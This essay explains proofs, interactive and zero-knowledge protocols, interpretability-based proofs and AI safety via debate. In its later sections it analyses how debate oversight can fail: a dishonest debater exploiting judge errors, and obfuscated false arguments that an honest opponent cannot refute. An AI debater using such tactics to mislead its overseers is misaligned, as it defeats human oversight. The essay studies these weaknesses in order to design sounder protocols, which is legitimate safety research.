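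### Finding the idea

Someone who knows only that a theorem is true can still do a lot with it. *Monotone Local Search* examines which other problems would get subexponential algorithms if the claims hold. Any problem that translates into 3-SAT with about n variables would. But if the solution has to be a connected part of a network, the natural translation needs about n log n variables. Anthropic's bound then has an exponent larger than n, which is too large to give a subexponential algorithm. This reasoning requires only the bound, but a researcher would have to know how the method works to find out whether it could be adapted to connected solutions.

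A Lean certificate also does not help predict how far the method will go. Brunner and colleagues propose to rest future lower bounds on the weaker Satisfiability Hypothesis, which they prove is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any fixed ε > 0. The new algorithms are much slower than that, so the hypothesis stands for now. Whether it deserves confidence depends on whether the idea behind the algorithms has been exhausted.

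Impagliazzo told the news agency AFP that he would have preferred a human discoverer who could explain their thought process. In the interview, in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), he says that people who solve a problem also share how they got there, which is "often more valuable than the solution itself". He expects AI to do most of the solving and people to verify and explain, at least until AI progresses further.

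The refutation of ETH was explained quickly. Shiva Kintali posted a simplified account of OpenAI's proof on the day it was announced (John D. Cook, 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*). His account gives an algorithm for every fixed ε > 0 and names four ingredients: sparsification, bounded occurrences, spectral replacement and rational interpolation. A month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published a different, 18-page proof, which they call elementary and self-contained (Cook, 2026, *An elementary refutation of ETH*). They used Astra extensively to learn about the problem and try out constructions, but say that the main ideas are their own. An AI thus helped two people find a proof that other people can read, of a result that AIs had found first.

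People are at earlier stages of understanding other proofs. In 2016, Henry Yuen proved a weaker version of one of OpenAI's results in quantum information. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he writes that he presumes the new proof is correct, since there is supposedly a Lean version, but needs time to digest it. He can already see that it starts where his own paper stopped. An AI system also proved a conjecture by Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis about when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. The proof's key step can be described briefly as a new inequality that comes from pairing binary inputs using determinants, as Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* (2026) explains.

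In a letter about the Riemann Hypothesis, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge gives specialists a one-sentence hint about the proof. An older argument, for a simpler relative of the hypothesis, counts certain points with multiplicity, which has no obvious counterpart among the whole numbers. Claude replaced multiplicity with a long chain of theta lifts, a known operation, and chose the length of the chain. A specialist may learn more from that hint than from the first million lines of the code. Alpöge expects that others will massively simplify the argument, probably very soon.

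These cases count against using the length of a known proof as a measure of explanation. The 17.4 million lines are only an upper bound on the length of the shortest proof, just as the size of a compressed file is only an upper bound on description length, and the bound could fall by a factor of a thousand next month. The length of the shortest proof is also a poor measure, because it takes into account proofs that nobody has found. Even when experts believed ETH, the shortest proof that it is false was no longer than the formal version of Mazor and Pass's 18 pages. For explaining a result now, the relevant length is that of the best argument that the speaker has and the listener can follow, which no theorem gives.

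### When understanding shortens a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to study the connection between length and understanding experimentally. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, they trained small neural networks to output the largest of a few numbers, then set out to prove that the networks were accurate. In the main case, a network reads four numbers, each with 64 possible values.

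One proof runs the network on all 64⁴ (16,777,216) inputs. This gives the exact accuracy, and nobody needs to know anything about the network to write the proof.

A shorter proof uses the network's mechanism, which gives more weight to larger numbers and copies the number with the most weight to the output. The proof groups inputs that have the same largest number, the same runner-up and the same last number, and checks only the worst case in each group. There are on the order of 64³, or 262,144, groups. If the network's errors are small even in those worst cases, the proof guarantees a high accuracy, though lower than the exact figure.

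Gross and colleagues tested 102 proof strategies on networks from 151 random starting points. They measured a proof's length by the computation needed to check it. Shorter proofs left less of the network as a black box, and a more accurate account of the mechanism gave a tighter guarantee. Length means little unless the guarantee is also considered, because "the accuracy is at least 0%" has a very short proof that requires no understanding of the network.

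Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, used the method to test other researchers' published explanations. Their networks learned to combine two rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 rearrangements and so 14,400 pairs. A proof based on their own account of the mechanism ran three times faster than checking every pair, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. They could not obtain any useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. Readers had found those explanations convincing, so the test revealed something they had missed. But even the improved account fell short of the 95% guarantee for more than half of the networks, which were very small.

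Part of the difficulty is that an account of a mechanism never matches the weights exactly. A proof has to bound the leftover errors, which a person could dismiss as noise, so it must allow for all of them pushing the output in the worst direction. If 100 components can each shift the output by at most 1, the proof must allow for a shift of 100, although independent random errors of that size would typically add up to about 10. Gross and colleagues identify this accumulation of unstructured errors as a key challenge for the method.

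## Convincing a limited checker, with or without explaining

The proofs discussed so far are texts that a listener, or a machine the listener trusts, must read in full. A listener who can ask random questions often needs to read far less. The wine test worked this way, and *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) defined the idea exactly.

In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power exchanges messages with a verifier who can toss coins and has to finish in polynomial time. The exchange must meet two conditions:

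- *Completeness*: if the claim is true and both parties follow the protocol, the verifier accepts with high probability.
- *Soundness*: if the claim is false, the verifier accepts only with small probability, whatever the prover does.

Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the verifier doesn't have to trust the prover, or even know what program the prover runs. The verifier only has to trust that its own coin tosses are random.

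*Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (Lund, Fortnow and colleagues, 1992) requires only that true claims pass with probability at least 2/3 and false ones with probability at most 1/3. The verifier can then repeat the exchange n times and take the majority verdict, which brings the chance of error below e^(−n/18). With 250 runs, it is less than one in a million. If true claims always pass, the verifier can reject at the first failure, so n runs reduce the chance of accepting a false claim from ε to εⁿ.

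Without the checker's random coin flips, interactive proofs cover only NP, the claims that have short written certificates, as Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson note in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*. A prover who can predict every question can write down all the answers in advance, which gives an ordinary proof.

Goldreich and colleagues also give a mathematical version of the wine test. Two graphs (networks of points and lines) are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one produces the other. To test a claim that two graphs are *not* isomorphic, the verifier secretly picks one, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it was. If the graphs are isomorphic, the shuffled copy could have come from either, so the prover can only guess. No known type of short written proof works for every pair of non-isomorphic graphs.

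### Checking a sum without adding it up

The sum-check protocol, which Lund and colleagues introduced, lets a verifier confirm the total of a sum that is too long to add up itself. ZKProof (2020) describes it as the only tool that designers of efficient interactive proofs need.

Take the formula "(x₁ or x₂) and x₃". The polynomial

g(x₁, x₂, x₃) = (x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂)x₃

is 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false, if 1 stands for true and 0 for false. Adding up g over all eight settings therefore counts the settings that make the formula true, and there are 3. The parties calculate modulo 101, which means that they keep only the remainder after dividing by 101. A polynomial also has values at numbers such as 5 and 7, which mean nothing as truth values, and the verifier uses these extra values to catch a false total.

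1. The prover claims that the total is 3 and sends X + 1. This is the sum of g over x₂ and x₃, with X in place of x₁. The verifier adds its values at 0 and 1, gets 1 + 2 = 3, and draws a random number from 0 to 100, say 5. The prover's claim is now that the sum with x₁ = 5 is 5 + 1 = 6.
2. The prover sends 5 − 4X, which is the sum over x₃ with x₁ = 5 and X in place of x₂. Its values at 0 and 1 are 5 and 1, which add up to 6 as they should. The verifier draws 7, and 5 − 28 = −23, which is 78 modulo 101.
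3. The prover sends 78X, which is g(5, 7, X). Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 78. The verifier draws 2, and 156 is 55 modulo 101.
4. The verifier works out g(5, 7, 2) directly. It is (5 + 7 − 35) × 2 = −46, or 55 modulo 101. This matches, so the verifier accepts.

Now suppose the prover claims that the total is 4. Sending X + 1 would fail the first check, so the prover has to send a different line, such as 2X + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 4. Two different lines agree at no more than one of the 101 numbers, and these two agree only at 0. If the verifier draws 5, the prover has to defend the claim that the sum with x₁ = 5 is 11. The sum is really 6, so the prover faces the same problem in the next round. At the end the verifier calculates g itself, which exposes any claim that is still false.

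The prover escapes detection only if one of the three draws hits the single number where the false line agrees with the true one. The chance is at most 1/101 in each round, so the checker accepts a false total with probability at most 3/101, or about 3 per cent. Running the protocol twice reduces this to less than one in a thousand. Georgetown University's *Lecture 4* sets out the protocol for any number of variables. For v variables of degree at most d each, the error bound modulo a prime p is vd/p, so a larger prime also reduces the bound. In this example, a prime near a billion would reduce it to about three in a billion.

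The verifier must draw each number only after receiving the prover's line. A prover who knew that the first draw would be 5 could falsely claim a total of 4 and send 57X + 24. Its values at 0 and 1 are 24 and 81, which add up to 105, or 4 modulo 101. At 5 it gives 309, or 6, which is the true value, so the prover could then answer honestly and pass every later check. Someone who reads the conversation afterwards can't tell whether the messages came in the right order, so they would have to trust the verifier or repeat the exchange to be convinced.

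With three variables, the verifier could have added up the eight terms itself. With 100 variables, the sum has about 10³⁰ terms, but the protocol needs only 100 rounds of short checks and one evaluation of g.

### A weak listener and an unlimited speaker

Lund and colleagues recall that theorists had generally expected interactive proofs to cover little more than NP. Few expected an interactive proof that a formula has no satisfying assignment. The sum-check protocol provides one, because the prover only has to show that the total is 0 modulo a prime larger than any possible total, so a positive total cannot also be 0 modulo that prime.

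Lund and colleagues' main example is the permanent. For a table of 0s and 1s that records which of 20 girls would dance with which of 20 boys, the permanent is the number of ways to pair everyone off. It is defined as a sum of 20! (about 2.4 × 10¹⁸) products. The prover can convince the verifier of its value in 19 steps that break a table into smaller ones and 190 steps that merge two claims into one. The verifier accepts a false value with probability below 10⁻¹⁴.

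*Lecture Notes 22* dates this result to 13 December 1989. Thirteen days later, Adi Shamir extended the method to every problem in PSPACE. He turned "for all" and "there exists" into arithmetic on polynomials, much as g does for "and" and "or", and added dummy variables to stop the degrees from growing too fast. No interactive proof can go further. A machine with polynomial memory can go through the possible conversations as it would the lines of play in a game, and so find the best chance that any prover has of convincing the verifier. If IP stands for the claims that have interactive proofs, the two facts together give

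IP = PSPACE.

In the game of 20 moves with ten options at each move, a speaker who knows that the first player can force a win could write out a winning strategy. The strategy would have to answer every possible sequence of replies, and the opponent's ten moves allow 10¹⁰ of them. As games get longer, the written strategy grows exponentially, but the conversation needed to convince a listener grows only polynomially. The listener becomes almost certain that the first player can force a win but may still not know what the first move should be.

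This also separates the work a verifier must do to be convinced from the length of a proof. Even if NP ≠ coNP, so that some tautologies lack short proofs, a polynomial-time verifier can become convinced of any tautology by questioning a prover. The verifier has a small chance of error, and the prover may need to do an enormous amount of work.

The verifier must also be able to inspect the claim. The sum-check protocol works because the verifier can turn the formula into a polynomial and evaluate it at 5, 7 and 2. Lund and colleagues note that Lance Fortnow and Michael Sipser had already constructed an oracle, a source of answers that can be queried but not inspected, for which the corresponding result about coNP fails. So if we model human judgement as an oracle, the theorem does not automatically apply to claims about that judgement.

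### Provers that are not all-powerful

An honest prover in the sum-check protocol may have to add up 10³⁰ terms, which no real speaker can do. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017; first version 2008) presents a protocol for computations that are already feasible. The prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier in nearly linear time, little more than it takes to read the input. Jin (2024), in *Doubly Efficient Proof Systems*, calls such protocols "doubly efficient".

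The protocol treats the computation as a circuit with gates arranged in layers. The prover starts by stating the output. Sum-check reduces this claim to one about the values in the layer below, and is repeated layer by layer down to the input. The verifier has the input, so it can check the last claim without the prover's help. The verifier's work grows with the number of layers but hardly with the number of gates in each, so it saves the most on wide, shallow computations, such as a billion gates in 30 layers. If each step depends on the one before it, the circuit has nearly as many layers as gates, and the verifier saves little or nothing.

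Sometimes the program being checked can serve as the prover. In the permanent protocol, the verifier asks only for permanents of other tables, or for values that follow from them, so Lund and colleagues let a checker put these questions to the program itself. Without needing a trusted program for comparison, the checker concludes with high confidence either that the program's answer is right for this table or that the program is wrong about some table.

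The PCP theorem, named after *probabilistically checkable proofs*, applies to written proofs. Sanjeev Arora and several colleagues established it in two papers whose full versions appeared in 1998. Anyone who has a certificate for an NP claim can rewrite it so that a verifier can check it by reading a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the certificate is. A correct proof always passes. If the claim is false, any text offered as a proof fails with probability at least 1/2. In an ordinary proof, by contrast, a reader who samples ten lines out of a million will miss a single bad line 99,999 times in 100,000. In principle, the 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples could be rewritten so that a reader could check it from a few hundred bits, though the file would be even longer. Unlike a conversation, a fixed text can convince any number of readers, as long as each one chooses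 which bits to read after the text is final.

### What a proof gives away

The sum-check protocol convinces the verifier but also reveals other information, so, as ZKProof points out, it is not zero-knowledge by itself. In the small example, the values of X + 1 at 0 and 1 reveal that one satisfying setting has x₁ = 0 and two have x₁ = 1. A verifier who ignores the rules can learn even more by choosing which numbers to send instead of drawing them at random. If it sends 1, the prover replies with the constant 1, so one of the two settings with x₁ = 1 has x₂ = 0. If it then sends 0, the prover replies with X, which is 1 when x₃ = 1, so the verifier learns that (1, 0, 1) is a satisfying setting. For a formula with a thousand variables, the same method could produce a solution that the verifier had no feasible way to find.

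The test for non-isomorphic graphs also leaks information, because a dishonest verifier can send a third graph and find out which of the two it matches. Goldreich and colleagues fix this by making the verifier first show that they already know which graph matches.

A zero-knowledge proof gives the verifier nothing except the truth of the claim. Goldwasser and colleagues had to define "nothing", and they did it by simulation. Let the verifier's *view* be everything that the verifier sees during the exchange, including the results of their own coin tosses. A protocol is zero-knowledge if, for every polynomial-time verifier, including dishonest ones, there is an efficient program called a *simulator* that

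- receives the claim but never communicates with the prover, and
- produces views that no efficient test can tell apart from real ones, whenever the claim is true.

If verifiers could have produced the whole conversation on their own, the conversation can't have increased what they are able to compute. *Perfect* zero knowledge is a stronger version, in which the simulated views have exactly the same probabilities as the real ones.

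A protocol about the number 1591 shows why the view has to include the verifier's coin tosses. Suppose the verifier secretly picks 100 at random, squares it, and sends the remainder after division by 1591, which is 454. The prover returns a random number whose square also leaves 454. There are four such numbers below 1591: 100, 788, 803 and 1491. If the reply is 803, an outsider learns nothing from the pair (454, 803), since anybody can pick 803 and square it. But the verifier also knows 100. The difference between 803 and 100 is 703, which shares the factor 37 with 1591, so the verifier has factored 1591. Two of the four possible replies give a factor this way, and the same trick works on numbers far too large to factor by any known method.

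### Three colours and locked boxes

Goldreich and colleagues' best-known protocol concerns colouring the points of a graph with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Suppose a university wants to hold its exams in three time slots. Each exam is a point, and a line joins two exams if some student takes both. A prover who has a timetable without clashes wants to convince an overseer that one exists, without revealing it. Each round goes as follows:

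1. The prover shuffles the names of the three slots at random, writes each exam's slot on a piece of paper and locks it in a box with the exam's name on the outside.
2. The overseer picks a line at random, which means two exams that have a student in common.
3. The prover hands over the keys to those two boxes.
4. The overseer checks that they contain two different slots.

If no timetable without clashes exists, at least one line joins two exams in the same slot, whatever the prover puts in the boxes. With m lines, the overseer catches this with probability at least 1/m in each round. After m² rounds, the prover's chance of escaping detection is at most (1 − 1/m)^(m²), which is less than e^(−m).

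If every pair among four exams has a student in common, the exams need four slots and have six lines, one for each pair. A prover who claims that three slots are enough gets caught with probability at least 1/6 per round and survives 36 rounds with probability at most 0.0014. A real university might have 1,000 lines, and about 13,800 rounds would then reduce the chance of accepting a false claim to one in a million. A computer could easily run that many rounds, though people would find it tedious.

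An honest prover reveals only two different slot names in each round, and the shuffle makes all six possible ordered pairs equally likely. Each round uses a new shuffle, so the overseer cannot combine answers from several rounds. A simulator can imitate this without a timetable. It guesses which line the overseer will choose, puts two different random slots in the boxes at the ends of that line, and fills the rest with arbitrary values. If the overseer chooses another line, it discards the attempt and tries again. It succeeds after about m attempts on average.

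The conversation convinces the overseer even though anybody could fake a record of it. A simulator can discard its failed attempts, but a prover who faces a live overseer can't. The overseer is convinced because they chose the line after the prover had locked the boxes, and a written record doesn't show that the choice came second.

In the digital version, encrypted messages replace the boxes. Each can be decrypted in only one way, so even a prover with unlimited computing power cannot change what is inside. Secrecy is less secure, because an overseer who could break the encryption would see the whole timetable. In an *argument*, by contrast, secrecy can hold against a verifier with unlimited computing power, but soundness holds only against provers with limited power. For an overseer who questions a much more capable speaker, a proof seems safer than an argument, since its soundness does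 not depend on limits to the speaker's computing power.

### Every short proof can stay secret

Three-colouring is NP-complete, so a prover can translate any NP claim into a graph that can be three-coloured exactly when the claim is true, and turn a certificate for the claim into a colouring. Goldreich and colleagues conclude that every claim in NP has a zero-knowledge proof if one-way functions exist. Later work extended this to everything in IP, and so to all of PSPACE, under the same assumption.

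"This theorem has a proof of at most a million symbols in this system" is an NP claim, because the proof is the certificate. A mathematician can therefore convince colleagues that such a proof exists without showing them any of it. *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It* (Blum, 1986) describes how to give an audience strong evidence that the theorem is true and that the speaker knows a proof, while revealing nothing about the proof itself.

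The assumption about encryption is probably needed. Goldreich and colleagues report later results showing that NP-complete problems cannot have perfect zero-knowledge proofs unless every claim in coNP has an interactive proof with a fixed number of messages, which most theorists doubt. The exchange also has to go both ways. If a zero-knowledge proof consists of a single message from the prover, the verifier could have settled the question efficiently alone, using coin tosses.

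### Measuring what the listener gained

*Knowledge complexity* measures how much a prover reveals, on a scale from nothing to everything. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff proposed a formula for it in an early version of their work but left it out of the published paper. Goldreich and Petrank explain the formula's flaw in *Quantifying Knowledge Complexity* (1997). Suppose a prover tosses a coin and, on heads, reveals a route that visits every point of a large graph exactly once. Finding such a route may be infeasible, but the early formula counts this as revealing at most one bit, because the prover sends nothing half of the time.

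In the definition Goldreich and Petrank prefer, a prover gives away at most k bits of knowledge if anything a verifier can compute efficiently by talking to the prover could also be computed efficiently with a helper who sends at most k bits instead. Zero knowledge is the case k = 0. Another version has no helper, but the simulator, which imitates the conversation without the prover, may fail most of the time. If a fraction 2^(−k) of its attempts look like real conversations, the prover has given away k bits. The two versions nearly agree because a simulator without a helper can guess the helper's k bits and be right with probability 2^(−k). Goldreich and Petrank prove that the difference is never more than a few bits.

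Knowledge complexity ranks messages very differently from the earlier measures. A string of 1,000 coin tosses carries 1,000 bits of Shannon information, and its conditional complexity is nearly always about the same, but its knowledge complexity is 0 because listeners can toss their own coins. If the listener already has a 1,000-bit number, a message giving its 500-bit prime factor counts for almost nothing by the two earlier measures, but it gives the listener up to 500 bits of knowledge if factoring is infeasible.

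Small amounts of knowledge can add up over many answers. Goldreich and Petrank describe a prover who answers questions about square roots modulo a large number N by giving only the last binary digit of the root. Each answer is worth at most one bit, but the listener can factor N after about as many answers as N has binary digits. In some other protocols, repeating the prover's message adds nothing.

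Knowledge complexity is a good measure of the computing ability a listener gains, but a poor measure of understanding. It excludes anything the listener could have worked out in polynomial time, so a clear explanation that saves a student a month of feasible work scores 0. The factor of N scores highly, although it gives the listener little to understand. The measure also excludes the listener's new conviction that a claim is true, because the simulator only has to imitate conversations about true claims. An overseer who was sure that no timetable could exist, and is convinced otherwise by the locked boxes, gains 0 bits of knowledge.

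### What a convinced overseer still lacks

These results suggest an argument about oversight:

1. The claim is a precise statement about things that the overseer has in front of them, such as a given graph, or a given program with its input and output.
2. The claim has an interactive proof, and the prover is able to carry it out.
3. The overseer's coins are unpredictable, and the overseer makes no mistakes in the checks.
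4. The overseer therefore accepts a false claim only with a known, very small probability.
5. So the overseer doesn't need to understand why the claim is true.

The argument is sound if the overseer only has to decide whether to accept that one claim. An explanation could make the overseer more comfortable, but they can already make the remaining doubt as small as they like. An explanation without such a test can also convince readers while missing something, as the earlier accounts of networks that compose permutations did.

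The third premise is doubtful for people, who make mistakes when checking, but a computer can do the checking. The first premise is a bigger problem. Suppose the university's records leave out a student who takes both Greek and physics. The graph then has no line between those exams, and the prover can honestly convince the overseer that the graph has a three-colouring. An overseer who saw the timetable, with both exams on Monday morning, might remember the student. Opening the locked boxes wouldn't reveal the clash, because the overseer only opens boxes for pairs that the graph marks as possible clashes. More rounds wouldn't help, because the graph does have a three-colouring.

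Taking part in a zero-knowledge proof also doesn't help a verifier decide any other question about the same input, as Goldwasser and colleagues proved. If the overseer later wants to know whether chemistry and history can share a slot, the earlier rounds establish only that some timetable exists. The overseer has to go back to the prover, who may no longer be available or have a reason to refuse. With the timetable in hand, the overseer could at least check whether the two exams already share a slot, or try moving one of them.

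A failed test is also hard to interpret. If the prover cannot open two boxes with different slots, a timetable might still exist. The definition of an interactive proof does not require the prover to convince anyone that a false claim is false. For a claim in PSPACE, the overseer could ask for a separate proof of its negation, which is also in PSPACE, but a prover with limited power may be unable to give one.

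Somebody also has to choose the claim to prove. Proving that a timetable without clashes exists does not rule out a student having three exams on the same day. The overseer could ask the prover to show that the timetable avoids this too, but only after thinking of that requirement. People often notice a missing requirement by looking at a solution that breaks it.

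## Debate and other protocols that rest on human judgement

The university's overseer could test the claim about the timetable because a graph recorded which exams clash. Much of what AI systems produce comes with no such record. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, give the example of a language model drafting a long legal contract. Whether a passage is acceptable depends on what a competent person would say about it, and paying someone to read the whole contract is too expensive for a single item of training data. The overseer wants to ask a person about a few passages and still be confident about the rest.

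Theorists represent human judgement as an oracle, which the parties can query but not inspect. A theorem *relativises* if it stays true when all the parties can query the same oracle, whatever it answers. IP = PSPACE does not relativise, because sum-check needs a formula that the verifier can evaluate at numbers other than 0 and 1. Nobody can write a lawyer's judgement as a polynomial, and a lawyer can't judge a clause whose truth value is a number other than 0 or 1.

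A cleverer protocol for a single prover would not help in general. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan that no efficient interactive proof works for every computation that consults an oracle. The difficulty arises when the oracle's answers follow no pattern and the conclusion depends on all of them. For example, a contract might be acceptable only if all 1,000 of its passages are acceptable. If passage 612 is bad and the prover denies it, the verifier can find out only by asking the person acting as the oracle about that passage.

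The model also idealises people by treating their judgement as an oracle. The oracle can't be wrong, because the theorems define the right answer as whatever it returns. If all the overseers share a misconception, a protocol that works perfectly will confirm it.

### Adding an opponent

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a way round the problem in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two AI systems defend opposite answers, and a judge with limited time decides between them. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, debate can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE. According to Chen and colleagues, this result does relativise.

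The game of 20 moves shows why a second prover matters so much. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims that the first player can force a win, and the other, Bob, denies it. They settle the matter by playing the game, with Alice moving first. If both play perfectly, Alice wins exactly when her claim is true, so the judge only has to look at the final position. The judge can decide who has won by a written rule or by personal taste, so the method still works with an oracle. A single prover couldn't settle the question this way, because it would also choose the opponent's moves.

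In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) sketch how the same idea handles a long computation. Alice writes down what she claims the machine's memory contained halfway through the run, and Bob says which half contains a mistake. They repeat this on that half until a single step remains, which the judge checks. A run of a trillion steps takes 40 rounds. If the remaining step is a question for a person, the person answers it.

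Debate depends on Bob objecting when Alice is wrong, because if he says nothing, the judge has no reason to look further. Chen and colleagues point out that debate needs two systems with equal abilities and proper incentives to oppose each other, and that one of them must tell the truth. Irving, Christiano and Amodei had acknowledged that this last condition depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie.

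### Twenty-three bits

Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask how much of a debate the judge has to read. They define the *debate query complexity* of a yes-or-no function as the fewest bits a judge can read, from the input and the transcript together, and still always reach the right verdict when the debater defending the right answer plays well.

The main tool is *cross-examination*. For example, suppose a circuit of "and" and "or" gates computes the answer, and Alice claims that its output is 0.

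1. Alice writes down the value of every gate.
2. Bob accepts these values or names a gate whose value doesn't follow from its two inputs.
3. The judge reads the name of the gate, its value and the values of its inputs, and checks that one gate.

For the formula "(x₁ or x₂) and x₃" with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 1, the output is 1. If Alice writes 1 for the "or" gate and 0 for the "and" gate, Bob names the "and" gate, because both its inputs are 1. If she writes 0 for both gates, Bob names the "or" gate, because x₁ is 1. Whenever Alice gives the wrong output, the value she writes for at least one gate doesn't follow from that gate's inputs, so the judge only has to check the gate Bob names.

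Naming one gate among s takes log₂ s bits, and the judge reads three more, so the debate query complexity is at most

log₂(size) + 3.

For a circuit of 2²⁰ gates, that is 23 bits. Alice has to write out 1,048,576 gate values, and the judge reads at most three of them.

The method also works on debates themselves. If a judge would normally need a circuit of m gates to reach a verdict, Alice can write out the judge's own working and Bob can challenge one step of it, so the judge reads only log₂ m + 3 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that for every problem in PSPACE, the judge needs to read only on the order of log n bits, where n is the length of the input. This is close to the minimum, because a judge must read at least log₂ n bits if the answer depends on all n bits of the input, and choosing at random where to look saves at most about three bits.

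The paper closes by claiming that a million-bit input needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem is, which is more than the theorem proves. If the judge's circuit has n³ gates, the bound for a million-bit input is 63 bits, which is still very little for the judge to read.

Counting bits leaves out most of what makes judging hard for people. A one-bit answer to "Is this paper correct?" can take a week's work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count each bit the same, and they list the effort that questions take a human judge as an open problem. The judge also has to know what the circuit computes and why its output would answer the original question, which may be most of the inferential distance.

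Cross-examination also makes the whole verdict depend on a single step. That is safe when the step is an "and" gate, which a computer can check. But if the steps are human judgements, and the judge gets 1 in 100 of them wrong, an argument with a million steps contains about 10,000 that the judge would get wrong. A dishonest Bob can defeat an honest Alice by naming any one of those.

### When nobody can find the flaw

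Bob's task is easy if he has unlimited computing power. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) credits Beth Barnes with showing in 2020 that debate can fail when both debaters have the same limited power. Alice may be able to produce, with little computation, a false argument that Bob cannot find the flaw in within any reasonable time. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

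For example, Alice and Bob might debate whether a 400-digit number that nobody can factor is prime. Bob knows from fast tests that it is composite, but he doesn't know a factor. Alice says that it is prime because no factor lies in the lower half of the range where one would have to be, and none lies in the upper half. At least one of these statements is false, but Bob can't tell which. Whichever half he challenges, Alice splits it again. After about 660 rounds, a single candidate is left. It almost certainly does not divide the number, so the judge decides for Alice.

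Alice doesn't need to know a factor either, so questioning her would reveal nothing. Bob can truthfully say that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument. In this example, the judge could run the fast test and ignore the debate, but most arguments that people need help with have no such test.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed *doubly efficient debate* in 2024. In their protocol, the honest debater needs only feasible computing power, but must be able to carry out the whole computation in question. Bob can then compare Alice's steps with his own and point to the first difference. This requirement excludes the example above, since checking every candidate factor is infeasible. Li and colleagues note that if each claim splits into q sub-claims and the splitting is repeated d times, the judge answers only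 one question, but the protocol's running time still grows like q^d.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) details a version of this protocol for judges who do not always give the same answer. Alice states the probability that each step comes out as "yes", and Bob can stop her when he thinks a figure is wrong. The judge then estimates that probability from repeated samples. The number of samples depends on a constant K, which limits how much small errors in these probabilities can affect the result. It does not depend on the length of the argument. For K = 1, the published formula still requires more than 19 million samples of a single judgement. Constants in such proofs are often larger than necessary, but this figure would have to fall by a factor of many thousands before people could do the judging.

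In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed *prover–estimator debate*, in which Bob estimates how likely each of Alice's sub-claims is to be true, so he doesn't have to find the false one. It avoids obfuscated arguments when a problem splits into parts stably enough that small errors in the parts don't change the whole. Li and colleagues describe two weaknesses. The guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so the protocol may accept a particular false answer. Also, for each dishonest strategy of Alice's, Bob has a reply that defeats it, but that reply may depend on her strategy in a complicated way.

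### Sixty-six papers or fifty

Li and colleagues keep the stability requirement and remove both weaknesses. In their example, an AI agent has written a social science paper and has to justify a statistical assumption. Everyone agrees that the assumption is acceptable if most of the relevant published papers are correct and support it.

Say there are 99 such papers, and Alice states that 66 of them support the assumption. If the assumption is unacceptable, at most 49 of the papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 statements are false. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he picks a false one with probability at least 17/66, or about 1/4.

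If Alice says instead that exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, a single false statement among the 50 makes her conclusion wrong. Checking one statement at random finds the false one with probability 1/50, and Bob can be certain only by checking all 50.

The protocol therefore lets Bob object that Alice's argument is too sensitive to error, and if he is right, she loses at once. Li and colleagues consider this rule natural for arguments made of fuzzy human judgements, since a conclusion that a single misjudgement could reverse deserves suspicion anyway. But an honest Alice may then lose even when her conclusion is true, for example if the literature really is split 50 to 49 and she has no other argument.

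To apply the rule to arguments other than votes, Li and colleagues use a quantity called *fractional block sensitivity*. Take Alice's answers to the q sub-claims and call a set of them *sensitive* if reversing every answer in the set would change the conclusion. Now give each answer i a weight tᵢ, so that every sensitive set has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total that achieves this:

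ρ = min { t₁ + … + t_q : tᵢ ≥ 0, and every sensitive set has total weight at least 1 }.

With 66 supporting papers out of 99, the smallest sensitive sets contain 17 of the 66, so a weight of 1/17 on each of the 66 is enough, and ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. With 50 supporting papers, each one alone is a sensitive set and needs a weight of 1, so ρ is 50. In an argument where all q sub-claims must be true, ρ is q.

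The weights also tell Bob where to look. He picks answer i with probability tᵢ/ρ. Why this works takes only a few lines:

1. If Alice's conclusion is false, some of her answers must be false.
2. Reversing exactly the false ones would make all the answers true, and so would give the true conclusion.
3. The set of false answers is therefore sensitive, and its total weight is at least 1.
4. So Bob picks a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ.

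Bob only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the sub-claims. He can calculate the weights without knowing whether any paper is correct, so an obfuscated flaw doesn't defeat him. His best strategy also doesn't depend on what Alice does, and the guarantee holds for each individual question.

### The cost of depth

The judge may be unable to decide whether a given paper is correct, so Alice has to split that claim into sub-claims, and the debate continues until it reaches one that the judge can decide. If there are d levels and the sensitivity is at most ρ at each, Bob picks a false claim at every level with probability at least ρ^(−d). The parties therefore have to repeat the debate on the order of ρ^d times to be likely to expose a false conclusion.

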